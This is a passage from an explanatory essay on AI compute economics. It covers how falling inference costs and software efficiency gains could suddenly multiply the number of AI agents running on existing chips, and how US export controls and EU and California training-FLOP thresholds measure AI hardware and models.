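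Redwood Research compares a system's cost with what a person would charge. A system that costs ten times as much as a human expert will find few buyers, while one that costs half as much could replace experts wherever the quality is good enough. With prices falling 13-fold a year, a system would go from ten times the expert's cost to half of it in about 14 months. Most of the economic effect could then come well after the technical achievement, and rather suddenly.

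### When copies could multiply at once

The number of copies of an AI system can also jump without any change in what each copy can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicts that companies will soon run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon after run them at more than ten times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, which quotes this forecast, compares several ways to estimate how many human-level systems there will be at first, including methods based on the ratio of training tokens to inference tokens and on the capabilities of the chips. It argues that a few expensive copies would change little at first, while many cheap ones would bring sudden change.

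New chips can produce large gains of this kind. NVIDIA reports that, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200 systems. But new chips don't improve the ones already in use, which companies replace over years. That is one reason the world's agent capacity grew only 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li found using Epoch AI's IPI.

A software change can take effect on all existing chips within days. Suppose a company has 200,000 GB300s and runs five agents of its leading model on each, or one million in total. If it trains a smaller model that does the same work with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's memory needs, the same chips could run 11.5 million agents. The company would need no new HBM, construction or export licence, and outsiders could not detect the increase from its chip purchases. Better use of existing bandwidth could add to the gain, since real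 servers reached only 30 percent of peak bandwidth in Epoch AI's fit.

No company has reported a sudden tenfold increase in the number of agents it can run with a leading model. DeepSeek's fourfold cut in cache size came with a new model. Once caches are small, the weights or the arithmetic limit the number of agents. The additional agents would also need useful work that can run in parallel.

Memory limits are more useful for predicting slow changes than sudden ones. HBM shipments limit how quickly companies can add hardware, but a forecaster who estimates the number of agents by multiplying the hardware by today's agents per chip could be wrong by a factor of ten within a few months.

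### Rules that count only arithmetic

Governments also use arithmetic to measure what AI hardware and models can do. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The main limit in the 2023 rules was 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed and scores about 2,400, so Nvidia could sell it in China.

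The H20 was at least as good at decode as the chip it replaced. Its memory is faster than the H100's, so it generates tokens about 1.2 times as fast when bandwidth is the limit. It is much slower at processing new prompts. In the Llama example, an H200 processes 30,000 input tokens in three seconds, while an H20 would take about twenty. The H20 would therefore be of little use for training a large model from scratch, but useful for serving reasoning models or generating rollouts.

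The United States has since added memory to its export controls on AI chips. In April 2025 it required export licences for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. In January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for chips such as the H200, with limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth. Exporters must also show that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes checking this by converting chip sales into HBM, packaging and logic wafers.

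The result of such a check can depend on the measure used. A million H200s equal about 400,000 GB300s in 8-bit arithmetic, but only 125,000 in agent capacity as measured by the IPI. They contain enough HBM for 490,000 GB300s. If memory were the only scarce input and could go into either chip, exporting the H200s would make American customers lose about four times as much agent capacity as the buyers gained.

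Laws on AI models still rely on training FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier developers uses a threshold of 10^26. These totals include reinforcement learning but exclude the computation a finished model uses to answer. A company could train a model just below the threshold and sell it with ten times the thinking time without changing the model's regulatory status. A limit on memory would not solve this, because DeepSeek's small caches let a company run much longer chains of reasoning on the same chips.
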